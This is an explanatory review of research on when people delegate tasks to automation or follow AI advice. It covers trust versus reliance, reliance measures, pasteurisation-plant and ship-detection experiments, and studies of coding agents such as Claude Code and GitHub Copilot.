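# Delegating Tasks to Automation and Taking Advice from AI: Trust, Reliance and Self-Confidence

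## The two arrangements and how reliance is measured in each

People use automated systems in two broad ways. They delegate a task and let the system's result stand, as when a pilot switches on the autopilot, or they treat the result as a recommendation and decide for themselves, as when a radiologist reads a scan and then looks at what the software has marked. Early experiments in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, used simulated industrial plants and cockpit aids. Many newer experiments use image classifiers and language models. Researchers study when people rely on a system and whether they do so in the cases where it is better than they are. Most of the answers involve how much people trust the system and how confident they are in themselves.

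### One task, done both ways

Suppose a person has to say which of three US cities a street photograph shows. Under *delegation*, the person hands the task to an image classifier before seeing its answer, and that answer is final. Under *advice*, the classifier recommends an answer and the person makes the final decision. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) describes an experiment that used the advice arrangement for this task. Participants first named a city on their own, then saw the AI's answer with its confidence as a percentage, then gave a final answer. Without help, they got 65.1% of the photographs right, which left room for good advice to raise their accuracy considerably and for bad advice to lower it.

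*Reliance* means acting on the system's output, either by handing the photograph over to it or by following its recommendation. *Overreliance* is relying on the system when the person's own answer would have been better, and *underreliance* is not relying on it when its answer would have been better. Older papers often use the terms *misuse* and *disuse* instead.

*Self-confidence* can mean a person's belief about how good they are at a task in general, or about whether they are right in a particular case. Someone may think they are good at recognising cities and still be unsure about one photograph. Either belief is well *calibrated* if it matches their actual accuracy. But good calibration is not enough to decide which photographs to hand over. A person who reports 65% confidence on every photograph and gets 65% of them right is perfectly calibrated but has no basis for choosing between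 them. Choosing requires *metaknowledge*, the ability to tell which cases they will get right and which they will get wrong.

Two more terms describe ways reliance goes wrong. *Complacency* means not checking enough on automation that someone has left to run. *Automation bias* means following a recommendation instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself, as when someone accepts the classifier's answer of "Chicago" without looking at the street signs.

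### Trust as an attitude, reliance as a behaviour

Researchers need to distinguish trust from reliance, although in ordinary speech a person who follows the classifier is said to trust it. Most use the definition in Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which describes trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Other writers had defined trust as a willingness to take a risk, or as the risky act itself. To separate these ideas, Lee and See borrowed a sequence from social psychology. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention to use it, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this sequence, trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour.

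According to Lee and See, trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it. Circumstances often keep operators from acting on their trust or distrust. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. An operator may also distrust a system but use it anyway because the workload is too high to manage without it. And someone can trust the city classifier completely and still answer alone because they are even more confident in their own judgment.

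### Three questions for sorting real cases

Few systems outside the laboratory are labelled as delegation or advice, but you can classify most of them by asking whether the person sees the output before choosing, whose answer counts, and whether the person can undo the choice.

Using an autopilot is delegation by the first two questions, because the pilot engages it before it has done anything and its output stands while it flies. But the pilot can take the controls back, so the choice is less final than sending off a photograph. How much that helps depends on whether anyone is monitoring the autopilot. Lee and See describe how the automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned. The crew could have intervened at any time but did not, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

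An alarm is closer to advice, since it sounds first and a person then decides what to do. People can reverse a decision to leave a building for a false alarm, but they may not be able to reverse a decision to stay during a real fire. An alarm's silence also acts as a recommendation to carry on. Some human-factors writers therefore call acting on an alert "compliance", keep "reliance" for doing nothing while the alarm is quiet, and use "dependence" for both together. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023), a doctoral dissertation in psychology, follows that usage, so its "dependence" is reliance in the broad sense. Using an alarm is also partly delegation, because an operator who stops watching the gauges and waits for the bell has delegated the monitoring but still decides how to respond.

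Code editors with a built-in language model suggest a continuation, which the programmer can accept with one keystroke and remove with another. This resembles advice because the programmer sees the output before deciding whether to use it, although the programmer has usually not written their own version to compare it with. A programmer who accepts forty lines without reading them, despite having the chance to, has in effect delegated the task.

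AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps on their own, mix the two arrangements the most. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that its coding agent, Claude Code, long asked for approval before each command or change to a file. The user had delegated the whole task but was receiving advice about each step. They saw a proposed command and had to predict its effects, and some commands are easier to reverse than others. In March 2026 the company added a mode in which, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the model makes the permission decisions for the user while separate safeguards check actions before they run. By August that mode was the default on several plans. Users were already moving in this direction on their own. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users shift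 towards automatic approval but interrupt more often when something looks unusual. The same tool can thus move from advice on every step to delegation that the user can take back, without any change in the task.

Some researchers treat delegation as a matter of degree. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), 56 participants watched short videos, answered a question about each, inspected an AI's responses, and then said whether they would have the AI summarise a similar video. They could reject the AI, use it with verification, or delegate fully. The middle option amounts to taking advice. Because the question was about a future video, the answers record intentions, not actual delegation. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation more broadly, to include the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, whereas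 in most experiments delegation decides only whose answer counts.

### Measures for each arrangement

The basic measure of delegation is the *delegation rate*, the share of cases that a person hands over. It can reveal differences between tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), for example, participants delegated travel questions and questions about images more often than grammar questions. The rate does not measure whether people hand over the right cases.

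Advice leaves more behind to measure, above all when the person answers twice, once before seeing the recommendation and once after. If the answer is a quantity, researchers usually compute the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a person estimates that a crowd numbers 400, the system recommends 600, and the person settles on 450. The weight of advice is the person's shift of 50 divided by the initial gap of 200, or 0.25. Staying at 400 gives 0 and moving to 600 gives 1. If the recommendation equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero and the case is excluded. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people. They found that people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was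 neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

An average of this kind can hide different ways of using advice. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) points out that a mean of 0.3 could come from someone who always moves three tenths of the way toward the advice, or from someone who ignores it seven times in ten and adopts it fully the other three. To examine each person separately, the study asked 89 people to make many estimates of the proportion of blue and orange in a moving display. Simple averaging was the best description of most participants. Earlier work with human advisors had found peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1 in the weight people gave advice, which suggests a mixture of habits.

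When the answer is a category, such as a city, a person can't move partway toward the advice, so researchers count cases. The *agreement fraction* is the share of final answers that match the system's. It overstates the system's influence because it includes cases in which the person would have given the same answer anyway. The *switch fraction* corrects for this: among cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice, it is the share in which they switched to the advised answer. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, similarly define reliance as the probability that the person goes with the AI, given that the two disagree.

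None of these counts separates good advice from bad. For example, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts, and the company suspects they did so out of habit. But most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands, so 97% could be close to the correct rate. To tell whether users approved too many, we would need to know how many prompts deserved a refusal.

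The remedy is a pair of rates, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out under the names *relative AI reliance* and *relative self-reliance*:

- relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice
- relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

A person who always follows the AI's advice scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and a person who always ignores it scores the reverse. Only someone who can tell good advice from bad does well on both, so reporting one rate without the other can hide a loss. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance, compared with explanations that only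 listed important features. People given examples corrected more of their own errors but also gave up more of their own right answers.

A combined score hides this kind of trade-off. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The effect of explanations on whether participants followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the paper warns against taking the gain as evidence that participants got better at spotting errors.

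### A worked example

To illustrate the measures, suppose a person and an AI each name the city shown in 100 photographs. Both are right on 60, only the person is right on 10, only the AI is right on 20, and both give the same wrong city on the remaining 10. Alone, the person would score 70 and the AI 80. Someone who always chose the right answer when the two disagreed would score 90.

One person delegates to the AI, handing over 12 of the 20 photographs that only the AI gets right and 6 of the 10 that only the person gets right. What happens to the other 70 does not affect the score. A second person with the same abilities receives advice from the AI and follows it on 12 of those 20 photographs and 3 of those 10.

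| Who is right | Photographs | Right answers with delegation | Right answers with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the person | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Only the AI | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 76 | 79 |

Both people beat their unaided score of 70, and both would have done better by handing over everything. The delegator delegated 60% of the photographs where that helped and 60% of those where it hurt, so delegating a random 60% would on average have done as well. The person with advice also accepted 60% of the recommendations that helped but only 30% of those that hurt, which gives a relative AI reliance of 0.6 and a relative self-reliance of 0.7. The three-point lead comes entirely from three right answers that this person kept. The numbers are made up, so they illustrate where a difference would come from but are not evidence that advice beats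 delegation.

The other measures give very different figures for the same case. The person with advice ends up agreeing with the AI on 85 photographs but has changed an answer on 15. Two papers can also report very different levels of overreliance for identical behaviour because they define it differently. Many studies count every acceptance of wrong advice, even when the person's own answer was equally wrong beforehand. By that definition, the person with advice overrelied in 13 of 20 cases of wrong advice, or 65%. Counting only cases where their own answer was better gives 3 of 10, or 30%. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of AI advice and found that ten used the broader definition and ten used the narrower one.

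Guo and colleagues object to case-by-case definitions on another ground. They compare how often a person sides with the AI with how often an ideally rational person would. They then divide the lost points into those due to how often the person relied on the AI and those due to which cases the person chose. In the example, if the photographs hold enough clues to show who is right, an ideally rational person sides with the AI in 20 of the 30 disagreements and scores 90. The person with advice sided with it in only 15, and by this definition underrelied, despite accepting three wrong recommendations. Fifteen well-chosen acceptances would have scored 85, so of the 11 points lost, five came from following the AI too rarely and six from following it in the wrong cases. The delegator handed over 18 of the 30, which is closer to the ideal, and could have scored 88 by choosing them well. Of the delegator's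 lost points, two came from the amount of reliance and twelve from the choice of cases.

Designers need to know whether people accept AI advice too often or on the wrong questions, because the two problems need different fixes. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. The original researchers had suspected overreliance. People did follow the AI somewhat more than was ideal, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting its answers on the wrong questions, and telling people to trust the AI less would not have addressed that.

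### What a delegated case hides

The arithmetic for the delegator works only because the example supplies both the person's and the AI's answers to every photograph. In a real delegation experiment, the person who hands a photograph over never answers it. Suppose the delegator hands over 60% of every group, 60 photographs in all. The experimenter sees that the AI got 48 of them right and 12 wrong. The person would have been right on six of those 12, which is overreliance, and wrong on the other six, where delegating made no difference, but the experimenter cannot tell these two sets apart. Underreliance is easier to find, because the experimenter can run the AI on the 40 photographs the person kept and see where it would have done better.

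Overreliance in delegation therefore has to be estimated, usually from a baseline, which is the person's accuracy in a separate block of trials without the system. With a baseline of 70%, the person would have got about 42 of the 60 right, and the AI got 48, a net gain of six. That gain is consistent with what actually happened, 12 errors avoided and six right answers lost, but it is equally consistent with six errors avoided and no right answers lost. Using a baseline also assumes that the photographs handed over were as hard as the rest. People with any metaknowledge will hand over the harder ones, on which they would have scored below 70%, so the baseline makes delegation look worse than it was.

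One solution is to collect people's answers before they decide whether to delegate. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) reports an experiment in which participants solved ten logic puzzles and only then chose whether their own performance or an agent's would determine a third person's payment. The experimenters had every participant's own answers, and they programmed the artificial agent to perform as well as the participants. This design is less realistic because people commonly delegate to save themselves work, and these participants had already done the work.

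Advice studies get the first answer more easily, and Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used a two-step procedure for at least part of the work. But asking people to answer first may change the behaviour being studied. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) gave 300 people the records of 15 university students and asked them to predict who would graduate and who would drop out. A simulated AI also made predictions, and it was wrong about four of the students. Some participants saw its prediction at once, others only after giving their own. Answering first increased overreliance in this task, although earlier work had suggested that it protects people against bad advice. A reliance rate from a two-step study may therefore not apply in an office where the recommendation is on the screen from the start.

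### Whether a trust rating can stand in for behaviour

Because trust and reliance seem so close, many researchers have measured one and drawn conclusions about the other. Patton's dissertation reviewed studies that had measured both, using a questionnaire for trust and a count of how often people used the system or agreed with it. Across people, the average correlation was about r = .13 (the figure in the review's discussion section) or .15 (the weighted mean in its results section). At either value, differences in trust account for only about 2% of the differences in how much people depended on the system.

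The average covers values from −.23 to .71, and the highest comes from an experiment with six participants. The studies also mix alarms, decision aids and automatic controllers, and researchers have measured trust with dozens of different scales. The relation between trust and use may therefore not be weak everywhere, but the average is too low to treat the two measures as interchangeable, as some published studies listed by Patton do. Trust was more closely related to how seldom people looked over at the automation than to their use of it.

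The correlation compares people with one another. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), the journal version of the review, also compared systems, using experiments that varied how reliable the automation was. Greater reliability raised both trust ratings and dependence, but trust ratings rose twice as fast. So a developer who makes a system more reliable and sees trust ratings rise can expect people to use it more, but will overestimate the increase if they judge it by the ratings alone.

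Newer studies of AI advice have less uniform results. Spillner and colleagues again found only a weak correlation between reported trust and following the AI. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a moderate correlation (r = .425) between people's ratings of their own reliance and their tendency to follow the recommendation, though the ratings accounted for only 18% of the variation in that tendency. A rating of reliance is closer to the behaviour than a rating of trust, which may explain part of the difference between the studies.

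When a study counts how often people followed a system and calls the result "trust", its finding about behaviour is still valid, but the label is wrong. Love and colleagues, for instance, describe the weight of advice as a behavioural measure of trust, while acknowledging that self-reports often diverge from it. Their experiment shows that most people averaged their own estimate with the machine's, but not what those people thought of the machine. Questionnaires have the opposite limitation. If a new interface raises trust ratings, it has changed an attitude, but showing whether people now choose better when to rely on the system requires a count of decisions, split by whether the advice was right.

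## Delegation: weighing trust against self-confidence

People deciding whether to hand over a task compare the system with an alternative, usually doing the task themselves. A trust rating covers only one side of that comparison. Experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant in the early 1990s led to the simple rule that people use automatic control when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and manual control otherwise. Self-confidence here means an operator's general belief in their ability to run the plant by hand.

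### The pasteurisation plant

Lee's (1992) doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports four experiments using the plant. Participants could use its three automatic controllers or do the work by hand. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) describes a later version in more detail. Its operators heated orange juice and could adjust the juice pump, the steam pump and the heater setting. The simulation used realistic heat-flow equations and included time lags, so adjustments took a while to show their effect. Operators tried to produce as much juice as possible without burning it or having to recycle it.

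Some faults disturbed the plant briefly and others continuously. Participants rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control, and Lee compared these ratings with the mode they chose. In the first experiment, a fault lowered trust gradually over several trials, and trust recovered slowly after the fault had gone. A participant's trust rating on a given trial therefore reflected how the plant had behaved recently as well as how it was behaving at the time.

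Trust alone did not explain who used the automation. Patton's review lists three correlations between trust and use from this early work, ranging from −.17 to −.23, with 18 participants. With so few people, these are indistinguishable from zero, and they provide no evidence that more trusting participants used automatic control more. The first experiment led to the proposal that self-confidence also mattered. Lee and his supervisor, Neville Moray, tested this in the second experiment, published in 1994.

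That experiment used a time-series model, which predicts each value partly from the values before it. In outline, it looks like this:

use of automation now = a × (trust − self-confidence) + b × previous use + individual bias + random variation

The analysis estimates the weights a and b from the data. Suppose an operator rates trust at 7 out of 10 and self-confidence at 5. The gap of +2 makes them more likely to choose automatic control. If a series of faults then lowers their trust to 4, the gap becomes −1 and makes them more likely to choose manual control. The individual bias accounts for people who tend to prefer one mode whatever their ratings.

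The model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of the three controllers. This is a close fit, but the gap between trust and self-confidence explains only part of it. Someone who has left a controller on for five trials will probably leave it on for the sixth, and any model that includes previous use will predict that. The published range does not separate the effect of the gap from the effects of habit and bias.

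In Lee's third experiment, the same type of model described people's choices under different faults. The individual biases also corresponded to participants' general attitudes towards automation. In the fourth experiment, people looked more often at automation they did not trust.

### What people ought to compare

The rule describes what people do. If the aim is to get as many cases right as possible, they should instead delegate a case when the system is more likely than they are to get it right:

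delegate if P(system is right on this case) > P(person is right on this case)

This assumes that a mistake costs the same whoever makes it, and it ignores the effort that delegation saves.

The two rules lead to the same choice whenever trust and self-confidence rank the person and the system correctly, even if both beliefs are inaccurate. Suppose a person gets 70% of cases right and the system gets 80%. If the person believes the figures are 85% and 95%, they greatly overestimate both but correctly hand the work over. If they believe the figures are 75% and 73%, they are much closer to the truth, yet they keep the work and do worse. When the person and the system are nearly equal, small errors of judgement can reverse the choice, but a wrong choice then loses little accuracy.

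The rules also differ in scale. Comparing one rating of trust with one of self-confidence produces one decision for the whole task. In the earlier example of the 100 photographs, a person who knew that they would score 70 alone and the AI 80 would follow the trust rule, delegate everything and score 80. To reach the possible 90, they would have to decide separately for each photograph whether to delegate it, which takes metaknowledge. A single comparison suited the plant's operators fairly well because they set a mode and left it running for a while, but it suits a set of separate cases less well.

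### Keeping the current mode

Some of the strongest evidence against a simple version of the rule comes from the same plant. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) examined what operators did before severe accidents. When faults made automatic control impossible, operators took over by hand, as the rule predicts. But when disturbances made manual control difficult, very few switched to automatic, even when continuing by hand led to a catastrophic failure. Engaging the automation took no more keystrokes than a manual command, so the effort of switching can't explain why they continued by hand.

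Lee and Moray concluded that these operators had a bias towards persisting with manual control. The rule could still hold if the operators stayed confident in themselves while the plant was failing, but in that case their self-confidence no longer matched their performance, and acting on it was dangerous.

Gao and Lee later built a reluctance to switch into a mathematical model. They define an operator's preference as trust minus self-confidence, and add a threshold:

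- an operator in automatic mode switches to manual only when the preference falls below −threshold
- an operator in manual mode switches to automatic only when it rises above +threshold

With ratings out of ten and a threshold of 2, an operator who rates trust at 7 and self-confidence at 6 has a preference of 1. This is below the threshold, so they keep the plant in its current mode, whether automatic or manual. Two people with identical ratings can therefore behave in opposite ways because they started in different modes.

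Gao and Lee checked the model against an experiment in which 24 people ran the later plant through 38 four-minute trials, some with faults in the automatic controls and some with faults in the manual ones. People spent nearly every trial entirely in one mode. Across four conditions, the model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how much operators relied on the automation. Gao and Lee had chosen some of the model's settings by searching for a good fit, so these percentages would probably be lower for new data. The effect of removing the threshold is more informative. In the condition where the full model reached 79%, a version that switched modes as soon as the preference changed sign reached only 6%.

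Operators in that experiment leaned towards automatic control, whereas those in the accident study had persisted with manual control. This may be partly because each trial in the later experiment began in automatic mode.

People who distrust automation and don't delegate to it may also never find out that they were wrong. Gao and Lee contrast a photocopier's sorting function, which people can judge only by using it, with air traffic radar, which controllers can watch whether or not they act on it. Someone who distrusts the sorter and never turns it on gets no evidence that might change their mind. People who receive advice are like the controllers, because they see each recommendation even when they reject it. Mistaken distrust may therefore last longer under delegation than under advice.

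### Being bad at a task is not enough

If people compared their actual ability with the automation's, those who do badly on their own would delegate more. Two lines of research after the pasteurisation plant studies found that they did not. In the mid-1990s, Victor Riley ran experiments on when people turn automation on. According to Patton, people used it less when their self-confidence was higher than their trust, in line with the rule. But their self-confidence was a poor guide to their competence, and their accuracy without the automation did not correlate with how much they used it. Making the task harder did not change use either, although Riley changed several things at once, so the effect of any one of them is hard to isolate.

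De Vries and colleagues (2003) gave people a route-planning task and an optional automatic aid. Patton reports that people again used the aid more the further their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence. They also used it more when it was more reliable. But participants who planned routes badly by hand were no more likely to use the aid than those who planned them well.

These results fit the rule if the weaker performers did not realise how weak they were. Patton cites research showing that people often overestimate their abilities, particularly on difficult tasks. They may also find it hard to see how much a system is helping them, since that requires comparing results with and without it. Designers therefore can't assume that the people who most need optional automation will use it.

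In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley were cautious about predicting whether people will use automation. They accepted that trust, workload and risk all influence use, but found that these factors interact and that people differ widely.

### Patton's three experiments

By 2023 the evidence for the rule still came largely from a few small studies. Patton tested it using larger samples and changing fewer things at a time. In all three experiments participants first did the task both with and without an automated aid, and later chose whether to have the aid on. The aid alerted them or pointed something out, but they still had to act or decide themselves. They were choosing whether to have an adviser, so the experiments test delegation only indirectly.

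#### An alert in a simulated warehouse

The first experiment had 155 undergraduates, but Patton excluded five. On one side of the screen, a truck slowly filled with packages. Once it was full, participants had three seconds to click a button to dispatch it. On the other side, they matched four-letter package codes, with four seconds for each. The aid displayed the word "DISPATCH" in large red letters when it detected a full truck. It was 86% reliable, missing one full truck and giving one false alarm in 15 trials.

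Patton made the code-matching task harder by using letters that looked alike, such as O, Q and C. Accuracy fell from 93% to 81% at matching and from 63% to 57% at dispatching trucks, and participants reported a higher workload. But they switched the aid on about equally often in both conditions, 60% of the time in one and 55% in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Each participant chose twice whether to switch the aid on. Those who never used it trusted it less than the others did, but people who used it once trusted it as much as people who used it twice. Self-confidence differed among all three groups, and was highest in people who never used the aid and lowest in those who used it both times. The gap between self-confidence and trust also differed between the groups. People who had first done the task without the aid were more likely to choose it, but the order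 did not affect the gap.

Participants were about as confident in the hard condition as in the easy one (6.33 and 6.55 on a ten-point scale), even though they did worse. If neither trust nor self-confidence changes, the rule predicts no change in use, which makes the result on difficulty less surprising. The aid also helped only with the trucks, while the difficulty was in the codes, so participants may not have connected the aid with the difficulty.

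The averages pose a different problem for the rule. Self-confidence was about one point higher than trust, so the rule, read literally, predicts that most people would leave the aid off. Yet more than half of the choices were to switch it on. One explanation is that people answered different questions on the two scales, so a 6 on one need not equal a 6 on the other. Another is that people can find an alert useful without thinking it is better than they are. Unlike an autopilot, which replaces the pilot's steering, an alert adds to a person's own watchfulness, so it can be worth having even if it catches only a few trucks that they would have missed.

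#### Finding a hostile ship

The second experiment varied the difficulty of the task that the aid helped with. Fifty-one people, one of whom Patton excluded, moved a ship around a screen that held 5, 10, 15 or 20 other ships. One of these was hostile, either hunting the participant's ship or shadowing it. Participants had to identify the hostile ship and say what it was doing. A machine-learning aid outlined suspicious ships in red or yellow. By the end of a trial, it had outlined the hostile ship 74% of the time on average. The rate fell from 89% with five other ships to 62% with 20. The aid sometimes outlined other ships as well.

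Participants got 26% of trials right without the aid and 43% with it, though some of that improvement may have been practice, because everyone worked without the aid first. In the last eight trials, the aid was off by default and participants could choose to turn it on. They used it 52% of the time with five ships and 63% with 20. This is the experiment's main evidence that difficulty affects whether people use the aid, but it is weak. Use did not differ reliably in a test across all four difficulty levels, only in a follow-up comparison of the easiest and hardest. Even with 20 ships, when participants most needed help, they left the aid off more than a third of the time.

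As in the studies by Riley and de Vries, accuracy without the aid was unrelated to use of the aid (r = .007). The gap between trust and self-confidence correlated with use in the expected direction (r = .27), but the correlation fell just short of statistical significance.

#### Changing the number of ships

The third experiment, with 86 people after exclusions, was meant to separate how hard a task is from how hard it feels. One group began with two ships and the other with 28, and then both had 15. Patton expected 15 ships to feel harder after two than after 28. The two groups rated them about equally hard, so the experiment could not answer its original question. It did, however, produce much larger differences in difficulty than the earlier ones:

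| | 2 ships | 15 ships | 28 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74% | 56% | 49% |
| Perceived difficulty (1–5) | 2.37 | 4.06 | 4.29 |
| Trust minus self-confidence | −0.11 | 0.97 | 1.18 |
| Aid switched on | 45% | 78% | 83% |

Use of the aid and the gap between trust and self-confidence both increased sharply between 2 and 15 ships and hardly at all after that. The gap grew mostly because self-confidence fell, from 3.31 with 2 ships to between 2.3 and 2.4 with 15, while trust barely changed. When the task became hard, people turned to the aid because they were less confident in themselves.

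Perceived workload rose along with use, and Patton concludes in the abstract that it influenced people's choices. But in a regression that included all the factors, the number of ships and self-confidence each predicted use, while perceived workload and perceived difficulty did not. Trust predicted use only until the number of ships was added to the analysis. The results therefore support an effect of large differences in difficulty, but it is unclear whether feeling overloaded causes that effect.

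Across individuals, the gap between trust and self-confidence correlated with use at r = .32, which accounts for about 10% of the variation between people. Self-confidence alone correlated with use nearly as strongly (r = −.28), and trust alone much more weakly (r = .12). In trials with only two ships, the gap did not predict use. Patton also asked people directly whether the automation was better than they were at the task. This question is the closest to the comparison in the rule, but the answers predicted use less well (r = .24) than the gap did.

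The 10% figure is far below the 60.9% to 86.5% from the pasteurisation plant, but the two measure different things. The plant model used data from the same operators over time and included their previous choices and personal biases. Patton's correlation uses only two ratings to compare different people. Trust and self-confidence could explain much of why a person changes mode but little of why some people use automation more than others.

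### Weak points in the evidence

In all three of Patton's experiments, participants rated their trust and self-confidence after they had chosen. Patton used this order in the first experiment to avoid making them think about trust when they decided. But the choice may have shaped the ratings. Someone who has just used the alert and dispatched every truck has reason to trust it more, and someone who has just managed without it may feel more confident. People may also rate the system and themselves to justify what they did. Either process would produce a relation between the choice and the gap between trust and self-confidence, even if the gap had not influenced the choice.

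The earliest studies, by contrast, followed few people over many trials. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, used another simulated process and reported some of the closest links between trust and use, from experiments with as few as six participants. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021), a replication with a simulated pasteuriser, found patterns inconsistent with theirs. This failure to replicate concerns trust, not its comparison with self-confidence, but it is a reason to be careful with results from the same period and similar tasks.

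People also have reasons to delegate that neither rating captures. Patton gives the example of drivers who turn on a car's automation so they can eat breakfast on the way to work. They may prefer to let the car drive even if they think they drive better. Most laboratory tasks give participants nothing else to do, which excludes this motive and may make self-confidence look more important than it is outside the laboratory. Trust may look less important than it is, because participants had to try the aid before choosing, whereas someone who distrusts self-driving cars can refuse ever to get into one.

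The evidence best supports a weaker version of the rule, in which people become more likely to use automation as their trust rises relative to their self-confidence. They do not switch at the point where the two are equal, and many keep using whatever mode they are already in. In some of the data, self-confidence has predicted use at least as well as the gap between trust and self-confidence, so a study of delegation that measures only trust may be leaving out the more useful measure.

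### Delegating to language-model agents

People can turn an aid that highlights ships on or off, but with an AI agent that plans and carries out a whole project, they can hand over anything from a single step to all of the thinking. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) studied this choice with 20 professionals at a large technology company: five data scientists, five designers, five product managers and five software engineers. Participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. They thought aloud as they worked with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in agent mode.

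The task was easy to get wrong because, as stated in the instructions, the data did not record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute. When the researchers gave the agent only the instructions, it constructed the substitute from some of the same variables it then used to predict it. The resulting model's accuracy of about 90% or more was therefore meaningless. Someone who accepted the agent's work would have a finished, impressive-looking notebook with a basic error in it.

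Before the session, participants rated their trust in AI for such work and how comfortable they were delegating it. Afterwards, two researchers coded how much each person had left to the agent, on a five-point scale from an autonomous agent to full human involvement. Participants' descriptions of their usual involvement were only weakly related to their involvement in the session. Of the 12 participants with less expertise in data science, seven had said they would be more involved than they were, and none had said they would be less involved. Some of the eight experts overestimated their involvement and others underestimated it. Some participants attributed the difference to the unfamiliar task, but the result is a reason not to use stated willingness to delegate as a measure of delegation.

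Experts more often broke the problem into parts, directed the agent's method and questioned its results, while novices more often pasted in the instructions and let the agent proceed. This roughly fits the trust rule, because people who know a subject well have more reason to rely on themselves. One designer, who trusted AI less than anyone else in the study, said she felt "uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to." She delegated anyway because she had even less faith in her own ability to do the analysis. She finished with low confidence in the result and a high mental workload.

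But the study can't test the rule properly. Its measure of expertise combined self-rated confidence with years of experience and how often people did this kind of work. Expertise and trust were also correlated (r = .51), and only one participant was an expert with low trust, so their effects are hard to separate. Familiarity with the data could matter more than expertise or trust. One data scientist with high trust in AI usually read only the agent's summaries, but said that with an unfamiliar dataset he would start with more manual work.

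People who delegated less and stayed more involved completed less of the notebook (ρ = −.59) but better understood what it did (ρ = .73). Those correlations come from 20 people or fewer, and the researchers treat the findings as hypotheses for larger studies. People who began with more trust ended more confident in their output (ρ = .68), but trust was not related to how complete or valid the work was.

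Expertise gave limited protection. Fifteen participants got as far as building a model, and 11 of the models contained the circular error. None of those 11 people, four of whom were experts, noticed it. One expert handed the work to three subagents (further agents that the first one starts) and ran out of time before reviewing the result. The normative rule says that a person should delegate the steps that the agent is more likely to get right, such as writing routine code, and construct the missing label themselves, since the agent was known to fail there. But participants had no list of the agent's weak points and had to find them as the work accumulated, which most failed to do.

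Data from everyday use of agents show how much autonomy people allow but not why. In Digital Watch's report, experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. They may trust the agent more, or they may have learned which actions need watching, and it's impossible to tell without ratings of trust and self-confidence. Anthropic's switch to automatic permission decisions by default would also increase delegation, without any change in trust or self-confidence, if users of coding agents keep the mode they start in, as the operators of the pasteurisation plant tended to do.

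## Advice: does self-confidence or trust decide acceptance?

People can judge advice on its merits. A chess player may accept a suggested move because it is clearly strong, whatever they think of the program. Trust and self-confidence matter more when people can't tell from the recommendation whether it is right. If the rule from the delegation studies carries over, they will then follow advice when they trust the system more than themselves. Three experiments that measured both attitudes reached different conclusions. One found that self-confidence mattered and confidence in the AI did not, one found the reverse, and one found that both mattered, with beliefs about the AI mattering somewhat more.

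### A chess assistant that is often wrong

In *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) gave 100 people 30 chess puzzles and an AI assistant. *Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. On each puzzle, participants chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final move. Good suggestions were the best move available, and bad ones were the seventh best, which always left the player at a disadvantage. For half of the participants, 80% of the suggestions were good in the first 20 puzzles and 20% in the last ten. The other half had the less accurate assistant first.

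Participants gained five points for a good final move and lost five for a bad one, and scores above 40 won a prize. Someone who accepted every suggestion could expect to finish with 30 points if the good assistant came first and −30 if the poor one did, so winning the prize required some judgement about when to accept.

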